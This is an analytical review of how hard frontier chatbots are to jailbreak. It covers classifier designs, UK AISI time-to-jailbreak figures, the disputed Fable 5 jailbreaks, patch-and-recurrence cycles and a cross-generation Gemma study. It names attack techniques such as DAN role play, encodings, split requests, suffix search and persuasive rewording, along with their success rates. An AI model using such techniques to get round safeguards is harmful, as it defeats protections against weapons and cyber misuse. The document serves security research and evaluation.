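Red-teamers again tried to get a model to answer eight questions about weapons. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's on more than five questions, and universal if it did so on all eight. The amount of computation is relative to the first row.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Attempts | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
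|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 13 | 4 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 1 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 0 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 0 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the lower cost. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because so few jailbreaks were found. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the one in the first row, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. If it had been as vulnerable as the two-stage system without a probe, that chance would have been about 48%, so these tests cannot show that the probe made the system harder to break. The time to find a universal jailbreak did increase, from an average of 27 hours against the original design to 100 hours for the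 only one found against the exchange classifier.

The zeros also apply only to the bounty program. Experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that had no probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Red-teaming of the final system, which lasted an estimated 1,736 hours, produced one high-risk jailbreak that took 30 hours to find.

Besides using little compute, a probe works on the chatbot's internal representation of a message. In principle, it can therefore use any information the chatbot has extracted from the message, which comes close to the parity that Wei and colleagues called for. On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming conversations, the probe's mistakes overlapped less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' mistakes overlapped with each other. The final system therefore averages the scores of the probe and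 an external classifier, giving the probe slightly more weight.

OpenAI has also adopted screening in stages. According to Anthropic's paper, a fast classifier in OpenAI's system first decides whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it.

Older jailbreaks now rarely work on Anthropic's models, whether because of classifiers, refusal training or both. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested fixed templates on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, including encodings, requests split into pieces and DAN-style role play. In about 47,000 attempts on each model, the templates succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. When Franco had an open model write new prompts and revise them after each refusal, the rates rose to 8.5% and 5.0%. On Fable 5.1, a later update, the same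 kind of search succeeded on 8.8% of requests, and a single persuasive rewording without revisions succeeded on 7.6%.

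## 2025 and 2026: How long universal jailbreaks take to find

An attack success rate shows how well particular jailbreaks work, but an attacker whose prompts fail can look for others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has therefore measured how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) summarizes two years of research on more than 30 AI systems. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information, which was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. The work needed to find them varied greatly.

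### What the institute timed

The testers are professional red-teamers who pose as attackers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies said that his team had spent two years looking for new attacks on most leading developers' models, often reporting what it found and helping to fix it. The team looks for methods that a user can apply repeatedly through a long harmful project, rather than ones that produce a single offensive reply.

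The institute measures the time and effort an expert needs to find a universal attack that gets a high rate of answers to requests the model was trained to refuse. Its main comparison used requests about biological misuse on two leading systems, which it does not name, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on the first system, but the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute rounds this to a 40-fold increase in time. The two attacks worked about equally well.

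The 10 minutes do not include the time someone else spent inventing the public attack. Part of the 40-fold difference therefore reflects whether a known jailbreak still worked. If the first developer had patched that attack, the tester would have had to look for another, and no one knows how long that would have taken. The seven hours an expert needed to get past the second system's defenses are a better measure of how well defenses work against new attacks.

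One search on each system is also a small sample, because luck affects how long a search takes. If a tester is equally likely to succeed in any minute of searching, however long the search has lasted, and the two systems are equally hard to break, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first about 2% of the time. If the second system were five times as hard to break, this would happen about 11% of the time. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the true ratio of difficulty could be far from 40.

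The comparison leaves out several other things:

- **Other subjects.** Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, so the same two systems might differ much less on other requests.
- **Novices.** The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but it did not time any.
- **Harm.** The rate of answers does not show whether a novice could use them.
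- **The testers' own progress.** Davies said that whenever defenders improved, his team also developed more sophisticated attacks. The second system may have faced a stronger attacker than the first, in which case the figure understates the improvement.

The institute credits the gains to layers of protection that several companies added, including training models to reason about safety rules, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and faster repair of universal jailbreaks. Comparing two whole systems cannot show how much each layer contributed.

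### Differences between developers, subjects and types of access

Davies gave approximate times for two further comparisons. The table sets them beside the 40-fold figure.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | About 10 |
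| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | About 30 |

The third row shows that a model can be well defended on one subject and poorly defended on another. A classifier that detects requests for help with biological weapons does not block requests for malware or harassment. UK AISI adds that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to defend, because a strict filter inconveniences fewer people. Protection also varied within subjects, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

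The time it took to find a universal jailbreak varied by developer, depending mostly on how much effort each had put into building and testing safeguards and which of its systems it had chosen to protect with the best ones. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were the hardest to protect. The institute broke them very quickly, in about the same time as the less well defended closed systems. A user who has the weights can switch off any separate classifier and easily remove the refusal training, as Qi and colleagues did to Llama 2 with six steps of fine-tuning. The developer also cannot patch copies that users run themselves. The institute saw some early promise in removing harmful material from the training data, but it is unclear how precisely this can work.

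### Whether smarter models resist better

Davies thinks investment has done more than gains in intelligence to make models more resistant. This view draws on a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked many models in various situations. The institute compared each model's average resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of hard science questions.

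In a linear fit, differences in GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). Davies said more capable models did slightly better, but by far less than the 40-fold difference between the two systems.

The weak correlation shows that capability alone is not enough to make a model hard to jailbreak. The institute also concluded that effort and investment matter most, based on what it saw while working with the companies. The competition data could overstate the benefit of capability, because the companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safeguards.

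A more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that its guard classifier does not, as Wei and colleagues warned in 2023.

### Robust on paper, broken on launch day

In August 2025, OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models. According to Dataconomy (2025), the company had run standard tests of refusal and jailbreak resistance on them, and they did about as well as its o4-mini model on benchmarks such as StrongREJECT. On the day of the release, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator announced that he had broken them.

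Pliny's prompt had several stages and included text that looked like a refusal from the model, which recalls the two-answer format of Walker's original DAN prompt. OpenAI had launched a $500,000 red-teaming challenge alongside the models, but Pliny published his finding instead of submitting it privately. Any later fix could protect only new versions, because people had already downloaded the weights.

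OpenAI's test results are compatible with Pliny's success because a benchmark consists of attacks written beforehand. Pliny could adapt to the model's replies, as the attackers did in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues.

The time needed also depends on the subject of the request. Davies said that a model may look very robust in its system card, the safety document a developer publishes at release, while people on Twitter quickly post toxic output from it. The system card may describe the few kinds of misuse the company has focused on preventing, while the posts often involve other requests. On one model, his team needed five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes for requests outside the company's main defenses.

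The public also has the advantage of numbers. If 500 people try a new model on its first day and each has a 1% chance of finding a jailbreak, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Only the successes make news, and one striking answer is enough for a post. When a developer says that no one found a universal jailbreak, it is referring to a much harder task.

Pliny told VentureBeat that, to his knowledge, no developer had ever fully patched one of his jailbreaks. When people told him that a prompt had stopped working, he said, he needed only "a few retries or a couple of word changes" to get it working again. A prompt that worked after retries may never have been patched, since the same prompt can fail and then succeed by chance, whereas one that needed new wording would be a jailbreak that had recurred. He did not distinguish between these cases, and he has a reputation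 to protect.

### The institute's tests in 2026

The timings in the 2025 report cover models released up to October of that year. UK AISI's red team had not announced a newer version of the comparison by November 23, 2026, but results for individual models have appeared.

In April 2026, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, CNAS reports. According to The Decoder, it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

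Six hours is close to the seven-hour figure from 2025, although the subject and model were different, and far longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for requests outside biology on one earlier model. OpenAI may have extended the kind of protection companies first built for biology to cover cyberattacks, but two results from different models are not enough to establish that.

For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that it had spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automatic searches for universal jailbreaks. That is as much computing as one Nvidia A100 chip, the unit OpenAI used, would do in about 80 years. The company said that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, applies a fix and tests again.

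The security company Penligent, describing the model's system card, reports that the UK institute nevertheless found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks supported long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and they appeared not to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI mitigated the particular attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected further red-teaming to uncover similar ones.

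Expert hours may also become a poorer measure of difficulty. In February 2026, the institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It refines them using only a system's replies, without the access to model weights that Zou and colleagues' suffix search required. When a program does most of the searching, the difficulty of finding a jailbreak depends more on computing power and on how many attempts the developer allows before banning an account.

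### Fable 5 and the disputed June jailbreaks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards. It warned at launch that the safeguards were tuned to be cautious and would sometimes block harmless requests.

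Within days, Pliny posted what he said was a bypass. VPNCentral reports that Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used it to get past the strongest safeguards and produce truly dangerous content. According to Daily Security Review, the company said the demonstration was not a bypass of its safety classifiers. The security expert Bruce Schneier, however, wrote on Schneier on Security that Fable 5's restriction on helping with cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

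Part of the disagreement is about which safeguard a jailbreak has to defeat. A prompt that gets the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse is a jailbreak, even if the classifiers still block the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic's denial concerns the classifiers, so it could be true even if Pliny jailbroke the model. The claim that he defeated the classifiers remains unconfirmed.

A second claim came from researchers at Amazon, who reported a way past the cyber safeguards. The report reached the US government, which responded on June 12 by barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

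Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, described the method as essentially a request to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company called it a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said that testers, including the UK institute, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It conceded that someone would probably find one eventually, and that no company could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

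Officials took a more serious view. CNAS reports that the administration described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner" and acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic gave it to her. She told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the report justified.

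*Redeploying Fable 5*, published by Anthropic on June 30, 2026, reports that the Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

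These comparisons suggest that the Amazon method gave attackers little they could not already get. But Anthropic acknowledged that the method had produced a behavior that the safeguards normally block. Anthropic classed the method as minor and placed it within the classifiers' safety margin, among requests that are probably harmless. A more serious jailbreak would unblock one specific harmful behavior, and the most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, would unblock a whole class of them.

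### The fix and what Anthropic measured

Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behavior in the Amazon report. The company said the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. The US government lifted its restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic said the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

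The 99% figure applies to one known technique and does not measure how the classifier performs when attackers change their approach, as they did after many earlier patches. The fix also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so some of its apparent strength may come from a wider safety margin instead of better recognition of attacks.

Five weeks later, Anthropic loosened a different set of safeguards. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026), it said that an update had cut by about 85% the number of times a biology question sent users to a less capable model. A system that testers found hard to break at launch may have looser rules a few months later, so a time-to-jailbreak measurement applies only to the configuration they tested.

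Anthropic wrote on June 30 that no one had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But CNAS, citing the model card, reports that the UK institute had developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the institute's jailbreak covered too narrow a range of requests to meet Anthropic's definition, which requires a universal jailbreak to unblock a wide range of cyber capabilities.

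Other evidence suggests that Fable 5 was stronger against known attacks than its predecessors but far from secure. The bug-bounty firm 0DIN tested its catalog of jailbreaks on successive Anthropic models and found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last number is probably too low, because the suspension cut the test short. Patches for the cataloged jailbreaks would also produce a steep drop, whether or not they stopped new ones.

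Across 7,826 harmful requests, Franco's automated search got 702 confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5 and 1,620 from Opus 4.8. The answers covered every category of harm tested, and the search usually got them within one or two revisions. Such a search can use a different prompt for each request, so it shows that the model has many separate gaps without producing a universal jailbreak.

### A July claim and the cost of an attack

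A broader claim followed in July 2026, that one technique worked on all major models. The people who made it withheld the details to disclose them to the developers first, so outsiders cannot check how many payloads the technique works with, or whether it defeats guard classifiers as well as refusal training. Policy Puppetry was described in similar terms in 2025 but did much less well than claimed in an independent test. The July claim may be better founded, but it is unconfirmed.

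FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 29, 2026) reports independent tests of four models from the same generation under identical conditions. FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to jailbreak, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models.

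The $14,000 lower limit applies only to the attacks that FAR.AI ran. An expert with a new idea might spend much less, as the UK institute's quick successes against GPT-5.6 before launch suggest, although OpenAI later mitigated the attacks the institute reported. The hundredfold spread is more reliable because all four models faced the same tests. It fits the institute's 2025 finding that resistance depends more on the developer than on how recent the model is.

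## What the intervals between fix and recurrence can show

UK AISI's timings and FAR.AI's cost estimates come from controlled tests of recent models. For earlier jailbreaks, the closest thing to a measurement is the calendar time between a patch and the first altered version that worked. The table lists the main cycles of patch and recurrence, with cells left blank where nobody has published the information.

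| Jailbreak and target | Disclosed | Fix | Worked again | What had changed | How firm the dates are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First DAN prompt, ChatGPT | Mid-December 2022 | | December 16, 2022 | Wording | Good to a day or two; no evidence of a fix |
| DAN 5.0, ChatGPT | February 4, 2023 | By February 7, 2023; kind unknown | February 7, 2023 | Token rules; a shorter prompt | Posts dated; fix only suspected |
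| Role-play prompts, GPT-3.5 | December 2022 onward | November 6, 2023; training or a classifier | | Typos, paraphrase, translation | Snapshot date exact; fix never announced |
| Published suffixes, several chatbots | Late July 2023 | By August 2023; block on exact strings | By August 2023 | New suffixes from the same search | Press reports from one research group |
| Suffixes, ChatGPT | Late July 2023 | About October 2023; output check, later withdrawn | By December 9, 2023 | Nothing on the attacker's side | One researcher's recollection |
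| Suffixes, R2D2 (open model) | Late July 2023 | Training on suffixes | April 2024 | New search method and a written template | Paper date; fix undated |
| Many-shot, Claude | April 2, 2024 | Before disclosure; kind unknown | | | Anthropic's own account |
| Many-shot, Llama 3 | April 2, 2024 | July 2024; fine-tuning | 2025 | Other researchers' dialogues | Publication dates; retest on a smaller model |
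| Skeleton Key, Microsoft products | June 2024 | By June 2024; prompt filter and software updates | | | Microsoft's own account |
| Policy Puppetry, eight vendors | April 2025 | | | | Disclosure date firm |
| Known techniques, Anthropic's public challenge | | February 3, 2025; guard classifiers | By February 9, 2025 | New text, ciphers, substituted words | Firm at both ends |
| Split requests and disguised answers, Claude | January 2026 | By January 2026; classifier reading both sides | After about 100 hours of testing | | Work recorded, but no date |
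| Amazon researchers' method, Fable 5 | By June 12, 2026 | By June 30, 2026; new classifier | | | Anthropic's own account |

Only five of the 13 rows have dates for both the fix and the recurrence, and just one of those, Anthropic's public challenge, has firm dates for both. Even in that row, the date of recurrence depends on how recurrence is defined. The Decoder (2025) reported that someone had passed all eight levels within six days, but Anthropic's Jan Leike said on February 9 that no one had yet found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later decided that one of the week's winning entries was universal.

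Several of the other dates are weakly sourced. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* supplies most of the DAN dates, and Malwarebytes' *Researchers break OpenAI guardrails* (2025) places Policy Puppetry in April 2025. An August 2023 WIRED article is the source for the block on suffixes and its failure. Fast Company Middle East also reported this, but it relied on WIRED's interview with Kolter, so the two articles count as one source.

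### What an interval measures

A short interval may reflect the number of people attacking. If they find a working variant mainly by trying things, then roughly:

days until recurrence = hours of work needed ÷ (attackers × hours each spends per day)

If a patch takes 100 hours of work to beat, one person working on it two hours a day needs 50 days, while 500 people at the same pace need a tenth of a day.

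Calendar time and hours of work can therefore give very different measures of how long a system lasted. Anthropic's classifiers lasted about six days in the public challenge, and participants put in about 3,700 hours over the week. The stronger of the two systems in UK AISI's comparison lasted a little over seven hours against one expert, or about one working day. Anthropic's classifiers therefore lasted about six times as long by the calendar and about 500 times as long in hours of work. Neither ratio shows how much stronger they were, since most of the challenge participants were not professionals and the expert attacked a different system.

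A patch may also fail quickly because it blocks only the known text. When the companies blocked the published suffixes, Kolter sent WIRED new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Bard. "We have thousands of these," he said. The new strings probably existed before the blocks did, so the interval was zero regardless of how many people were trying to get around them.

In other cases, the developer may have decided that a better fix was not worthwhile. Kolter called defending chatbots "a matter of economics" and explained the withdrawn output check the same way. He did not think a chatbot did much harm by explaining how to hotwire a car. In image recognition, he said, the known defenses reduced performance so much that nobody adopted them. He wanted heavy investment in protecting systems that process untrusted data, where an attack could do more damage. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging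 Face described a similar trade-off in Vice, saying that developers could keep abusive material out of the training data from the start, but that this was "much more onerous, and much more expensive".

Meta released Llama Guard, its guard classifier, on a Thursday in December 2023. Later that day, Kolter's group ran its suffix search on the classifier and found a string that made it label any request safe. Meta had not designed Llama Guard to resist such attacks, and the search needed only the model's public weights. The interval of a few hours therefore doesn't show how long a patch made for suffixes would have lasted.

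Severe flaws can get quick attention. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation combined ordinary software vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacked ChatGPT Agent, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. This was not a jailbreak, and developers can often close a software vulnerability for good by correcting the code, so the speed of that fix is a poor guide to how fast a company can teach a model to refuse.

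Long intervals are just as ambiguous. Shen and colleagues found five public prompts that got GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer about 95% of the study's test questions. The oldest prompt had been online for more than 240 days. OpenAI may have tried and failed to block it, or may have had more urgent work.

### What the public record leaves out

The most serious bias is that successful patches are underreported, because users post when a jailbreak starts working again but rarely when an old prompt still fails. Developers also provide little information. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, three other organizations that run or develop models, and the prompt-sharing site FlowGPT, but only one of the five, LMSYS, had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted their paper.

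Statisticians call a case censored when the observation ends before the event happens. Leaving out censored cases makes patches look less durable than they are. Suppose a tester follows ten patches for a year. Four fail, after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, and six hold. Public reports would contain only the four failures, which lasted 25 days on average, but the typical patch lasted more than a year. In the table, the blank cells for Skeleton Key and for many-shot prompts on Claude could mean that the patches held or that nobody outside the company has tested them.

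Model updates are a second source of error, because they can weaken a safeguard as well as strengthen it. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, a single persuasive rewording succeeded 3.00% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. An observer who tested only Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 would credit Anthropic with a good patch, while one who tested only Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 would see an 18-fold rise and might attribute it to better attacks, although the method had not changed.

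Old prompts also get few retests, and most of those use the original text. The system card for OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a test that inserts known jailbreaks into requests the model should refuse. Such a test can catch a patch that has lapsed, but it cannot measure how well the patch blocks variants of the same jailbreak. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt published attacks and ran them all on the same ten models. The strongest succeeded more than 90% of the time on up to eight of them, and the study warns that testing with an outdated set of attacks misses weaknesses that newer attacks expose.

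A successful retry can also look like a recurrence, as may have happened with Pliny's prompts. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly sent the same harmful requests. The success rate appeared to be 100% when they checked only for refusal phrases, and 50% when another model judged the answers.

The choice of scoring method adds more noise. *JailMeter* compared scoring methods on 330 responses that contained no stock refusal. Its figures imply that only 73 of them fully answered the harmful request. The method used in *JailbreakRadar* would have counted about 305 as successes, while the one from the StrongREJECT benchmark identified only about a quarter of the 73. An apparent recurrence could therefore come from a change of scoring method.

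Testers differ in access as well as skill. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave UK AISI unpublished safeguard prototypes, internal policy guidance and versions of its models without guardrails, while DAN's users had only a chat window. Davies, who leads the institute's work on jailbreaks, called time-to-jailbreak "a pretty rough metric" even for his own team.

Companies protect some subjects much better than others, so a recurrence involving insults is weak evidence about weapons. Even within one subject, protection varies by developer. Malwarebytes cites a test by the security company Palo Alto Networks in which one of three platforms stopped barely half of the jailbreak attempts.

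### Three readings of the cycles

Some patches seem to memorize examples, so the developer blocks the prompts it has and anything else still works. The block on published suffixes fits this description. Other patches also stop rewordings the developer never saw. GPT-3.5's November 2023 snapshot did so to some extent, since typos in 1% of the words barely revived the best prompt. The guard in *Rapid Response* did much better, cutting the success rate of unseen variants by more than 90%.

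Another reading is that a patch stops one technique but not the next. A model trained against role play would refuse new characters but still answer an encoded request. But patched techniques have also worked again in new text, as when some ciphers succeeded in Anthropic's public challenge although the company had trained a classifier to block them. And patches have stopped techniques they were not made for. The models that Wang and colleagues trained to reason resisted role play and a fake cipher without seeing any jailbreaks in training.

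People who dispute this reading often disagree about what counts as one technique. R2D2's developers had trained it to resist suffixes from Zou and colleagues' gradient search. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) got harmful answers from it on every request they tested, using a written template and a suffix found by random search, which needs only the model's next-token probabilities. The patch failed to cover the technique if it is defined as "machine-made suffixes", but if it is defined as "suffixes from gradients", the patch may have covered it and the attackers switched to another. A fair test would have to define the categories before anyone sees the results.

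On the third reading, patches make attacks take more effort without removing the vulnerability. The best evidence for this is the rise from minutes to hours in UK AISI's tests. If equally skilled attackers needed no more effort to break successive versions, that would count against the claim that patches make attacks harder. A system that stayed unbroken despite far more effort from testers would count against the claim that the vulnerability remains. This second claim is hard to refute because its supporters can always say that the testers should have tried longer. It becomes testable only if it specifies an amount of effort, such as a prediction that $100,000 of work will break a given system.

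The readings differ in what they predict for a newly patched model:

| Attack on the patched model | Patch memorized examples | Patch covers the technique | Patch raises the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Fails | Fails | Usually fails |
| Rewording | Works as before | Fails | Works after more tries |
| Same technique, new text | Works as before | Fails | Works after more tries |
| Different technique | Works as before | Works as before | Works after more tries |

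### Data that would separate them

To fill in this table, testers would need to run all four kinds of attack on dated snapshots from before and after a patch. They would spend the same effort on every snapshot, use the same judge throughout, and record how many tries each success took. They would also send the plain requests, to catch changes in what the model refuses without a jailbreak.

Retests would also need to run attacks developed on the new snapshot against the old one, a control that most omit. A prompt tuned to one model may fail on another for that reason alone, and only testing in both directions can distinguish this from a patch.

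*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) came closest to this design. It covered four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models, released between 2024 and 2026. An automated search evolved attacks on each model, trying about 10,000 prompts per run and keeping the best one for each combination of one of six strategies, one of six encodings and a category of harm. Mitra ran the search three times per model, then replayed every set of attacks on the other three generations. A language model judged whether each reply was harmful.

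| Model | Plain requests | Attacks evolved on other generations | Attacks evolved on this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7 billion parameters) | 5.2% | 4.7–7.9% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 5.2% | 7.9% at most | 19.0% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 11.3% | 4.5–6.7% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 4.6% | 1.4–2.8% | 12.3% |

Attacks from Gemma 3 worked 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2.4% on Gemma 4. Much of that drop must come from the attacks being specific to one model, because attacks from the later generations also mostly failed on Gemma 1, and Google cannot have patched Gemma 1 against attacks that did not exist when it came out. For the same reason, the shrinking number of 0DIN's cataloged jailbreaks that work on each new Claude model may not be due to patching alone.

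The fresh attacks are more informative because they used the same strategies and encodings on every generation. Their success on Gemma 4 therefore came from old techniques in new text, which counts against the idea that Google had closed off those techniques. With an equal budget, the search succeeded about a third as often on Gemma 4 as on Gemma 3, as expected if fixes make jailbreaks take more effort to find. But it had succeeded more often on Gemma 3 than on Gemma 2 in every run, so robustness did not rise steadily. Mitra suggests that adding image input to Gemma 3 may have disrupted its safety training, and lists other possible causes that the data cannot rule out.

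The success rate for cybercrime fell from 83% on Gemma 3 to 2% on Gemma 4, while the rate for misinformation fell only from 80% to 53%. Near-zero rates could mean that Google closed those gaps or that a successful jailbreak on those subjects takes more than 10,000 tries.

Three runs per model are too few for statistical significance, and the generations differ in size and design, unlike two snapshots of one model. A larger judge agreed with only 74% of the harmful labels it checked. The study's November 2026 revision counted a reply as a success only if it was harmful as well as not a refusal, and its results suggest that old attacks do not often survive an upgrade. An earlier version, using the same experiments, counted every reply that was not a refusal, which put transfer into Gemma 3 at 44–46% and would have suggested the opposite.

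Studies of commercial models have done parts of the experiment. *JailMeter* found that attacks succeeded less often on newer models, but its researchers had written the attacks using Llama-2-7B or GPT-4o mini. Mitra's results suggest that this mismatch, rather than better safety training, explains some of the decline. The red-team study of Fable 5 ran fresh attacks on successive versions. Attacks that adapted to replies or used persuasion produced 94% of the confirmed jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 and 97% on Fable 5. This suggests that Anthropic had covered the known templates well but that a search could still find new prompts.

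Timm and colleagues used the most useful design for testing whether the cost of a jailbreak is rising. They applied the same setup to successive models from Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. They started testing Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a lower reasoning setting, but planned to retest any promising jailbreak at a higher one. Repeating the test at each release would show whether the cost keeps rising, but not why, because a guard classifier sits outside the model and a company can change it without issuing a new snapshot. To separate the effects of training from those of the classifier, companies would have to archive their old classifiers and let testers rerun attacks against them.
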